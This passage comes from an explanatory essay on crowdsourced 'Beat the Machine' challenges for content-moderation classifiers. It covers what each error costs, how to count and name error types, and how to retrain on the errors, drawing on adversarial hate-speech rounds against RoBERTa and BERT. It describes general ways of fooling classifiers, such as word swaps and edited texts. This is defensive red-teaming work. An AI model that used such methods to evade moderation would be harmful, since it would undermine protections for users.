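The judges' mistakes probably made the challenge look worse than it was, because false errors inflate a low error rate proportionally more than a high one. Correcting for judges who mislabel 5% of pages at random lowers the hate-speech yield from 27% to about 24% for the challenge and from 9% to about 4% for the random sample, which raises the ratio between them from 3 to 5.5. On adult content, the ratio rises only from 1.6 to 1.8. Disputed pages have the opposite effect, because workers look for arguable cases, which are less common in a random sample.

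For a cleaner comparison, an organiser can mix the pages from both methods in random order and have the same judges label them without knowing which method found each page. The only added cost is the sample itself.

### What each error cost

At a 27% yield, finding one hate-speech error took an average of 3.7 submissions. At the 2011 rates, base pay for those submissions came to less than a cent and the bonus was at most 50 cents, so the total was at most about 51 cents per error.

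The real figure was probably lower, since workers earned less for errors the classifier made with less than full confidence. Under the proportional formula, they earned 50 cents for each of the quarter of errors made with full confidence and at least 25 cents for each of the others, so the average error cost at least 32 cents. An organiser who wants only the fully confident errors pays for four errors to get one, so each one cost between about $1.30 and $2.

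These estimates depend on the 2011 rates and leave out the judges' pay, Amazon's fees and the small bonuses for pages on which the classifier was right but unsure. Provost (2017), in *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, gives a simpler payoff, credited to the 2015 journal article, of $1 for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent if the machine "already knows". If that phrase covers near misses, a firm pays about $1 for each confident error and almost nothing for anything else.

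Random labelling costs about $96 for each missed hate page it finds, almost 190 times the cost of an error found through the challenge. The same $96 also turns up about 1,000 false alarms, so an error of any kind costs less than 10 cents. Random labelling is therefore expensive only for missed hate pages, the errors that the firm most wants to find.

Beat the Machine and stratified sampling differ less in cost per error than in yield, because the organiser of a challenge pays for the reader's time plus a bonus. The table uses the student interns' pay rate from the talk, which works out at 7.5 cents a page, and assumes that every challenge error earned the top bonus.

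| Cost per error of any kind | Adult content | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sample read by interns | 47¢ | 83¢ |
| Challenge judged by interns | 81¢ | 79¢ |

Sampling found errors more cheaply than the challenge on adult content. It would have been far cheaper in both categories if Mechanical Turk workers had read the sampled pages for about half a cent each. At that price, a firm that cared only about errors found per dollar would have no reason to run a challenge.

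The case for the challenge depends on the confident errors it finds. Including the interns' time, each fully confident error cost at most about $3.20. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that finding one by sampling may take millions of pages. Each million pages would cost $4,800, even at Mechanical Turk rates.

### Whether the errors form patterns

Unrelated errors are of little use to a firm. Attenberg and colleagues trained a model on the challenge errors to tell missed offensive pages from false alarms. It did fairly well in cross-validation, so the errors followed some pattern. To see whether sampling would have found the same errors, they trained a second model on the errors from the stratified sample and tested each model on the errors used to train the other.

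The model trained on sampled errors did worse in its own cross-validation, as expected, since many of those pages lie near the classifier's decision boundary, where offensive and harmless pages look alike. Neither model did well on the other model's set.

Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the challenge exposes systematic errors in areas that sampling leaves unexplored. The evidence supports this. The challenge errors were not random oddities, because a model could learn from them. They also seem to differ from the errors that sampling finds, since a model trained on one set did not work on the other.

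The test is much weaker evidence of how many kinds of error the workers found. Suppose every missed page is a Finnish adult page and every false alarm is an English page about breast cancer. A model trained on these errors could separate them almost perfectly by language alone, but it would then fail on the sampled errors, which are mostly borderline English pages. The test can therefore give the same results whether the workers found one common kind of error or ten.

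| What the workers found | Test on other challenge errors | Test on sampled errors |
|---|---|---|
| One large hole | Good | Poor |
| Ten large holes | Good | Poor |
| Hundreds of unrelated oddities | Poor | Poor |

The 2011 results rule out the last row but don't distinguish between the first two. Workers in those trials did return to the same weaknesses in the classifier, so the possibility is real. Too much variety would even lower the score, because a model can't learn a type of error that appears only once.

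Cross-validation can also exaggerate how general a pattern is. If workers submit several pages from one website, some will end up in the training part and others in the test part, and the model can succeed by recognising the site's menus. An organiser can prevent this by keeping all pages from each site in the same part.

Holding out whole workers can also help show whether they found different kinds of error. The organiser trains the model on errors from all workers but one, tests it on that worker's errors, and repeats this for each worker. If the score is much lower than in ordinary cross-validation, the workers probably found different kinds of error, but if it stays high, they probably found the same ones. This is only a rough guide, since one worker may have found several kinds and two workers may have found some of the same ones.

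A good score also doesn't mean the firm can fix the classifier. Ipeirotis's team could learn to recognise the errors but had not managed to add them to the classifier without making it worse.

### Counting the types

To measure variety directly, someone has to sort the errors into types and count them. A plain count can mislead, because a challenge with 96 Finnish pages and one page from each of four other types has five types on paper. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in a forest where one species makes up nearly all the trees. One of their solutions is the effective number of types,

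N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²),

where p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the errors that belong to each of the k types. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two errors drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same type.

If five types each hold 20% of the errors, the squared shares sum to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the effective number of types is 1/0.2 = 5. If one type holds 80% and the other four hold 5% each, the sum is 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65, and the effective number is about 1.5. The second set of errors is only a little more varied than a set with a single type.

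The table compares three invented challenges, each with 100 confirmed errors.

| Errors in each type | Types found | Effective number | Chance that the next error is a new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5 | 5.0 | close to 0 |
| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 1.5 | close to 0 |
| One type with 70, nine with 2 each, twelve with 1 each | 22 | 2.0 | about 12% |

The last column uses the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the share of errors that are the only one of their type as the chance that the next error will be of a new type. In the third challenge, 12 of the 100 errors are the only one of their type, so that chance is roughly 12%. The organiser can use this figure to decide whether to continue a round. If each new type is worth $20 to the firm, a 12% chance of finding one is worth $2.40 on average, well above the 50 cents that a confirmed error costs. The estimate assumes that workers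 keep searching as they have so far, so it fails if the organiser changes the payoff scheme.

The third challenge also shows why the effective number should be reported with the count of types. Its effective number is only 2.0, well below the first challenge's, but its workers found 22 types, and the firm may care most about the rare ones.

Larger collections of errors contain more types simply because they are larger. If a challenge produced 500 errors and a stratified sample produced 40, comparing the number of types directly would favour the challenge. The organiser can instead draw 40 of the 500 at random, count the types, repeat this a few hundred times and compare the average with the number of types in the stratified sample.

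The count also depends on how finely someone divides the errors. In the 80/5/5/5/5 example, suppose the 80% are adult pages in foreign languages. Splitting them by language into four types of 20% each raises the effective number from 1.5 to 5.9, although the errors are the same. Two rounds are therefore comparable only if both use the same rules for naming types. An organiser who pays a bonus for new types has a further reason to fix the rules early, because workers will argue for the finer division.

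### Naming the types

The name of an error type should show the firm what went wrong. "Kitchens" is too vague because it leaves out what the classifier mistook for what, and why. *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) names each type of image error with three parts: the true class, an object the classifier missed or wrongly relied on, and the class it chose. One example is a kitchen the classifier called a conference room because it missed the oven. Another is a conference room it called a living room because of a sofa.

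Software first groups similar images and picks one to represent each group. One set of workers marks the objects a person would need to see to recognise the scene, such as an oven or a sink. Other workers see a heat map of the areas that most influenced the classifier and name the objects there. The difference between the two lists suggests the cause of the error. If the classifier was confident about other images in the same group, the software then flags them as probable errors of the same type.

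Sharifi Noorian and colleagues created most of the errors themselves so that they would know the right answers in advance. For instance, they removed ovens from the kitchens in the training images so that the classifier never learned to connect ovens with kitchens. They recruited 600 workers on Prolific, 300 for each task, and paid each worker $1.15, or $690 in total before any fees. The workers' descriptions covered 300 images from each of two collections.

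The method's F1 score was on average 31% higher than that of the best earlier method, the algorithm by Lakkaraju and colleagues. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are real errors with the share of real errors that the method flags. The gain ranged from about 3% to 64% across comparisons. The method did badly on the smallest error types. In the three cases with 9 to 16 images, at most 16% of the images it flagged were real errors of that type. A challenge that pays for novelty would mostly bring in types of about that size, so an organiser should expect to name them by hand.

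Workers found some errors that the researchers had not planted. For example, the classifier labelled a hospital room a bathroom because of its sink and counter. An organiser can act on a description like this by looking for other rooms with sinks.

The three-part name also suits text. A missed page might be "hate speech, missed a coded insult, labelled benign", and a false alarm might be "news report, relied on a quoted slur, labelled hate speech". The organiser can test the middle part without a heat map by replacing the coded insult with a common slur and running the classifier again. If the label changes to "hate speech", the insult was probably the cause. If it doesn't, something else on the page is causing the "benign" label, and the error belongs to a different type.

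An error can have more than one cause. Parrish and colleagues allowed several for each picture in Google's image challenge, so the causes' shares add up to more than 100% and don't fit the formula for the effective number. An organiser can ask for one main cause and record any others separately. Having two people independently sort the same 50 errors also helps. If they disagree on many of them, the sorting rules need more work before anyone compares rounds.

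## Retraining on the errors and running further rounds

Once someone has sorted the errors into types, the firm can block or flag pages of a given type, estimate how many more there are, train a second model to recognise them, or retrain the classifier. Retraining is the most ambitious of these and the most likely to go wrong, so it makes sense to start with the others.

### Blocking, counting and routing

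Suppose workers have shown that the classifier calls Finnish adult pages benign. The firm can put the submitted pages on a block list the same afternoon and add a rule that sends every Finnish page with many images to a reviewer. The block list covers only pages already found, and the rule also sends the reviewer harmless pages, such as those of Finnish furniture shops. But both are easy to reverse, and neither changes how the classifier labels other pages.

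Rules work less well for a coded insult. If the insult is also the name of a fruit, a rule on that word also flags grocery sites, so the firm has to look for other words near it.

How much more to spend on an error type depends on how common it is. In the earlier example, judges found 4 real errors among 20 pages drawn from 50,000 matches, which suggests that about 10,000 pages are affected. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2,900 to 21,800 pages. If the judges read 200 pages and find 40 errors, the interval narrows to roughly 7,000 to 13,000, and at the interns' rate the extra 180 pages cost $13.50. A block list is enough for ten such pages, but 10,000 may justify training a model.

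A second model like the one that prices repeats can do the job of the Finnish rule more precisely. It checks only pages the classifier labels benign and sends probable errors to a reviewer. The classifier doesn't change, so it can't get worse at what it already does well.

The running cost depends mainly on how often the second model flags harmless pages. Take a million pages that the classifier called benign, 100 of which are Finnish adult pages. A model that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest sends about 1,080 pages to reviewers. At the interns' 7.5 cents a page, that is $81, or about $1 for each adult page caught. If it wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the cost rises to more than $9. (These rates are invented.)

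A firm with many error types may want a model for each. Jakubik, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue that sending every difficult case to people strains limited resources. They propose training "artificial experts" on cases from unknown classes that people have already reviewed. Their system automatically assigns each new case to the expert that suits it. For the advertisers' firm, one expert might handle foreign-language adult pages, and another might handle pages whose text is all inside images.

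In 2020, Liu and colleagues extended Beat the Machine by having workers describe what the confident errors have in common, and called the result "patterned" Beat the Machine. As Han and colleagues describe it, these patterns are used to train a second classifier, which searches for more errors. Han and colleagues think this would be harder with complex images, where people struggle to define a pattern.

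In the study of misclassified kitchens by Sharifi Noorian and colleagues, software using the workers' descriptions found just over 60% of the errors of the described types in one collection and 42% in the other. Compared with the software alone, adding the descriptions raised precision (the share of flagged images that were real errors) by 26% and recall (the share of errors found) by 10%.

Precision also depended on the suspected cause of the error. In the first collection, 91% of the images flagged because a classifier had relied on the wrong object were real errors, compared with only 52% of those flagged because it had missed an object. A queue in which half the images are fine is acceptable for human review, but a firm that blocked everything in it would wrongly block many publishers.

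### Why retraining can make a classifier worse

In his 2011 talk, Ipeirotis reported that his team could not add the errors to the existing classifier without degrading its performance. His slide gives no figures and doesn't explain what the team tried. Attenberg and colleagues leave the question open in their paper and mention two conflicting precedents.

One is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Repeating the outliers, the points furthest from the line, can ruin the fit. Suppose five points lie exactly on the line y = x, at x = 1 to 5, and a sixth point at x = 5 has y = 0. The best-fitting line through the origin has the slope

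Σxy / Σx².

Without the sixth point, the slope is 1. With it, the slope is 55/80, or 0.69. If the modeller includes ten copies of the sixth point to make the line account for it, the slope drops to 55/305, or 0.18. That line fits none of the original points and still misses the sixth.

The other precedent is boosting, which has benefited greatly from emphasising errors. It trains a series of models, each giving extra weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. Later models therefore correct earlier ones without replacing them. In that respect, adding a second model alongside the classifier is closer to boosting than copying errors into the training data is.

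Outliers probably don't fully explain the 2011 failure, because the errors in those trials formed patterns that a model could learn.

The new examples may all have the same label. If the firm adds 50 Finnish adult pages to training data that contain no other Finnish pages, the classifier can learn to treat Finnish itself as a sign of adult content and then flag Finnish newspapers. The firm can avoid this by also adding ordinary Finnish pages, ideally ones that resemble the misclassified pages in everything except the adult content.

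Repeating examples also distorts the classifier's confidence. If the firm repeats every hate-speech page in its training data k times, the classifier's odds of hate speech rise by a factor of about k on every page. With k at 50, a page that previously got a 1% chance of being hateful, or odds of 1 to 99, now gets odds of 50 to 99, or 34%. The classifier now flags any page that used to get more than about a 2% chance, which is a serious problem when benign pages outnumber hateful ones a thousand to one. The firm can correct this by dividing the odds by 50. If it repeats only the errors, the shift varies by kind of page, so no single correction works.

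A simple classifier that adds up word weights may not be able to learn to correct some errors. It can catch a coded insult made of ordinary words only by raising the weights of those words everywhere. Language models have less trouble with this.

Finally, the test set may have hidden the benefit of retraining. If the 2011 team drew it from the firm's old collection, it contained no Finnish adult pages, so learning to catch them couldn't raise the score, while any new errors on other pages would lower it. Retraining would then have appeared to hurt performance even if it helped on the web.

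### Retraining in batches

Han and colleagues had more success with images, though the conditions favoured them. They trained a classifier on about 1,000 pictures of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on pictures that also included airplanes, giraffes and clocks. It mislabelled every picture from these three new classes, often with high confidence.

Their software chose which pictures to add by ranking the other test images by similarity to each picture, once using the classifier's features and once using human-written captions. If the two rankings disagreed and the classifier's confidence was at least 65%, the picture was probably a confident error. The researchers added about 100 of the most suspicious pictures with labels taken from the captions, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. The captions came from an existing dataset, so no workers searched for errors or earned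 bonuses.

The table shows what happened when they added only pictures from the three missing classes.

| Training run | Errors on the missing classes | Errors on the original classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 529 of 529 (100%) | 29 of 508 (6%) |
| 3 | 262 of 486 (54%) | 39 of 492 (8%) |
| 5 | 130 of 501 (26%) | 35 of 488 (7%) |
| 9 | 95 of 520 (18%) | 59 of 526 (11%) |

Overall accuracy rose from 46% to 83% by the fifth run and hardly improved after that. Retraining also nearly doubled the error rate on the original classes by the ninth run, and much of that rise came after the fifth. About 100 pictures of each missing class produced most of the benefit, and going beyond 200 added almost nothing.

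Adding only the missing classes requires already knowing which they are. When Han and colleagues let the software add pictures from all six classes, the classifier needed ten runs to reach 82%.

Retraining also made the remaining errors easier to catch. At first, the classifier's average confidence in its wrong labels was 79% for the missing classes and 68% for the original ones. The two averages became about equal after two runs of retraining in the first version and nine in the second. Han and colleagues describe this as pushing confident errors into near misses. But the 65% threshold limits the benefit. In the first run, the median confidence of errors on the original classes was 64.9%, so a reviewer who read everything below the threshold would have caught only about half of them.

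This was an easier problem than the one the 2011 team faced. The classifier had not been trained on airplanes, so the new pictures conflicted little with what it had learned. The hate-speech classifier already had a class for hateful pages but missed unfamiliar examples, some of which may have looked a lot like benign pages.

### Explaining an error before correcting it

Adding a verified error to the training data teaches the classifier about that error and may teach it about similar ones. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) tried to reach error types that nobody had found. They used two language models as classifiers, BERT, with 110 million parameters, and Llama 2, with 7 billion. The classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive, whether two sentences meant the same thing and whether a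 sentence answered a question.

Software altered the test texts by swapping words or characters to produce enough errors. In one example, it replaced "sad" with "dejected" and the classifier called the text positive with 94% confidence. Either a person or GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, wrote an explanation for the error, such as that the classifier struggles with less common words. The same person or model then proposed a different cause that might produce other errors, and wrote new examples to match each explanation. The researchers retrained the classifier on the original training set plus these examples, which amounted to 2% of that set's size.

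For comparison, they also retrained a classifier on the errors with the correct labels, which is the obvious way to use the results of a challenge. The table shows how many confident errors BERT made on texts with swapped words. An error counts as confident if BERT gave the wrong label with at least 65% confidence.

| Training data added | Same meaning? | Film reviews | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
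| None | 952 | 1,882 | 1,923 |
| Errors with correct labels | 911 | 1,732 | 1,796 |
| Examples by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 851 | 1,241 | 1,536 |
| Examples by people | 418 | 1,518 | 2,028 |

Averaged across both classifiers and both kinds of alteration, examples written by GPT-3.5 Turbo cut confident errors by 23.4%, and examples written by people cut them by 21.7%. Adding the errors themselves to the training data cut confident errors by about 8%.

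The results for corrected errors closely resemble a mild version of what happened in 2011. On film reviews, BERT made 150 fewer confident errors on altered texts, but its accuracy on the 12,500 unaltered ones fell from 94.8% to 93.9%, or about 110 more errors. When the software altered characters instead of words, BERT made 61 fewer confident errors and about 140 more ordinary ones. With the new examples, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in every test, and in some it rose.

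People did best on the task they understood. Their examples halved the errors on sentences with the same meaning, and one worker noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible verse, which GPT-3.5 Turbo missed. But several people did not understand the question-answering task, and their examples left BERT with more confident errors than before. The 168 participants earned $12 an hour, and the human study cost $1,072, compared with $46 for the language model. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-3.5 Turbo, so matching the best human examples probably costs less now.

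These gains are for errors that software produced, and the researchers tested the result with the same software. Word swaps and misspellings are a problem in moderation, but a classifier that handles "dejected" correctly may still miss an entire genre of abuse. The 65% threshold was also low, although Lippmann and colleagues report that errors fell particularly at the highest confidence levels.

### Repeating the challenge against each new version

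The surest way to learn whether a repair worked is to have people attack the repaired classifier. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) did this with hate speech over four rounds. The first classifier was RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, trained on 468,928 texts from eleven public datasets. After each round, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues trained a new version with that round's texts and made it the next target.

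They recruited and trained 20 annotators, who worked flexible hours over four months. The pay was £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, and covered training and meetings. They report no bonus for fooling the classifier. Any wrong label counted, however low the classifier's confidence, so some of the errors are near misses.

In the first round, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier and immediately saw its answer. From the second round on, half of the entries were existing texts edited to reverse the correct label, for example by changing the target of an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. In the last two rounds, annotators looked at real hateful content for ideas and changed it substantially before using it. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled the disputed ones.

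| Round | Entries | Fooled the classifier | Hateful texts passed as harmless | Harmless texts labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The fall from 54.7% to 27.7% is an imprecise measure of the classifier's improvement. Annotators wrote the edited texts without seeing the classifier's answer, which probably lowered the rate from the second round on. They also became more skilled, which raised it, so Vidgen and colleagues think the figures understate the improvement.

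From the second round, when annotators began recording the type of hate, the classifier misclassified 55% of texts supporting hateful people or movements and 46% of texts expressing subtle hostility, but only 18% of explicit threats. People also find the subtle cases harder to judge. Agreement among the annotators fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the share of subtle texts among the hateful ones rose from 15% to 29%.

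Even without a bonus to encourage repetition, many annotators in the second round reused a sentence and changed only the group it insulted, partly to cover more groups and partly to raise their success rate. The classifier learned these templates easily, so they added little, and the researchers banned them.

### Did the later versions improve?

After each round, the researchers set aside 10% of the texts for testing. The table shows each version's macro F1 score on these test sets. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, and its maximum is 100.

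| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round doubled the classifier's score on that round's test set but did not improve its score on the fourth round's. The classifier had learned to handle what people wrote in the first round and little else. The second round raised the scores on every test set, and the third hardly changed them.

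Unlike the first round, the second included edited pairs, and the researchers repeated its texts 100 times in training. The round had about 8,000 training texts, so the copies made up roughly 60% of the classifier's training data. The copying helped, although the regression example suggests it should have done serious harm. On the fourth test set, the classifier scored 74.8 when trained with the copies, 71.6 when trained on the same data without them, and 63.4 when trained without round 2 or any copies. Most of the gain therefore came from the new texts.

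Copying worked less well with the first round. Repeating its texts five times raised the score on the first test set from 88.8 to 90.2, but lowered it from 67.2 to 62.9 on the third and from 63.4 to 60.9 on the fourth. This may be because two-thirds of the round 1 texts were hateful and none came with an edited counterpart. The researchers chose the number of copies by trying several on held-back data. An organiser should do the same, using held-back data from more than just the latest round.

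Training on a single round also worked poorly. A version trained only on round 4 scored 69.6 on the round 4 test set, while the version trained on the public datasets and rounds 1 to 3, with no round 4 texts, scored 76.0.

Vidgen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts that cover 18 expressions of hate and 11 kinds of harmless text that resemble them. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first version to 95% for the fourth. The best classifier that HateCheck's creators had tested, from a service called Perspective, scored 77%. The second version classified 91% of the hateful texts correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first version had. This is the Finnish newspaper problem again, and it was gone by the fourth version. The fourth version's score may be inflated, because in round 2 the researchers gave annotators a list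 of known weaknesses that overlaps with what HateCheck tests.

After the second round, the classifier scored well on texts from annotators whose other texts were in its training data, but its scores dropped substantially when the researchers left some annotators out of training. They then filled about half of each test set with texts from annotators who had contributed no training data. Anyone who retrains on a challenge's errors needs to do the same, because otherwise the test mostly measures how well the classifier has learned a few people's habits.

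In 2019, Dinan and colleagues had already asked crowd workers to break a BERT classifier for toxic comments and retrained it on the results. According to Vidgen and colleagues, the final version was better at handling figurative language and offensive comments without swear words. In *Hatemoji* (2022), Kirk and colleagues applied the same procedure to hate expressed through emoji. Adding 5,912 new examples made their classifiers much better on emoji without reducing their performance on plain text.

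### The cost on ordinary inputs

People wrote all the texts in Vidgen and colleagues' test sets to be difficult or to probe a known weakness. None of the sets is a sample of ordinary posts, so a firm can't use the gains to predict what will happen to the other 99.9% of its pages.

The best evidence on this point is the randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Compared with models trained on normal questions, models trained on questions that workers wrote to fool a model usually did better on other sets of such questions, but worse on a varied collection of question sets from other sources. The size of the effect may not carry over to a classifier with two labels, because a wrong answer in question answering can take many forms. The result is still a good reason to add a challenge's errors to a larger body of ordinary data instead of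 training on them alone.

A firm can use its own pages to measure how many false alarms retraining adds. Suppose it screens a million pages a day, 1,000 of them hateful. The retrained classifier catches 95% of the hateful pages instead of 90%, but its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. It then catches 50 more hateful pages a day and raises about 2,000 more false alarms, or 40 for each extra catch. If interns read every flagged page, each extra catch costs $3, compared with $1 for the better second model in the earlier example. If nobody reads them, the advertisers lose 40 harmless pages for every extra hateful one they avoid, and the firm has to decide whether they would accept that.

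Measuring such a small change in the false alarm rate would take tens of thousands of labelled pages if the firm tested the two versions on separate samples. It is much cheaper to run both versions on the same million pages and have judges read only a sample of the pages on which they differ, because pages that get the same label from both can't affect the comparison.

### Preparing the next round

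Before a new round, the organiser should run the retrained classifier on every verified error from earlier rounds to see which types it now handles and whether an old weakness has come back. Errors used in training are a weak test, so it helps to keep some workers' submissions and a few whole error types out of the training data. If the classifier improves on a type it never trained on, the improvement has generalised beyond the training examples.

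Retraining also changes the confidence scores that the bonus depends on. An organiser who corrected the old classifier's scores has to correct the new one's, or workers may earn twice as much for the same near miss in one round as in the next. The second model, which sets the price of repeats, needs retraining too. It learned where the old classifier fails, so it may set a low price for a page that the new classifier gets wrong for a different reason.

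Workers will find the retrained classifier harder to beat. If their success rate fell from 55% to 28%, as it did for Vidgen and colleagues, workers paid only by the bonus would earn about half as much for the same effort, and the organiser would have to roughly double the bonus to keep them. Workers who return from the previous round will start with the weaknesses they remember, which helps check whether retraining fixed them, but newcomers are more likely to look for other weaknesses.

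To find out whether retraining has made the classifier harder to beat, the organiser can keep the old version running and randomly assign each worker to the old or the new one, without telling them which. The workers' skill, the task and the pay are then the same for both versions, so any difference in confident errors found per hour comes from the classifier. The organiser can also check whether the errors found in the old version beat the new one.
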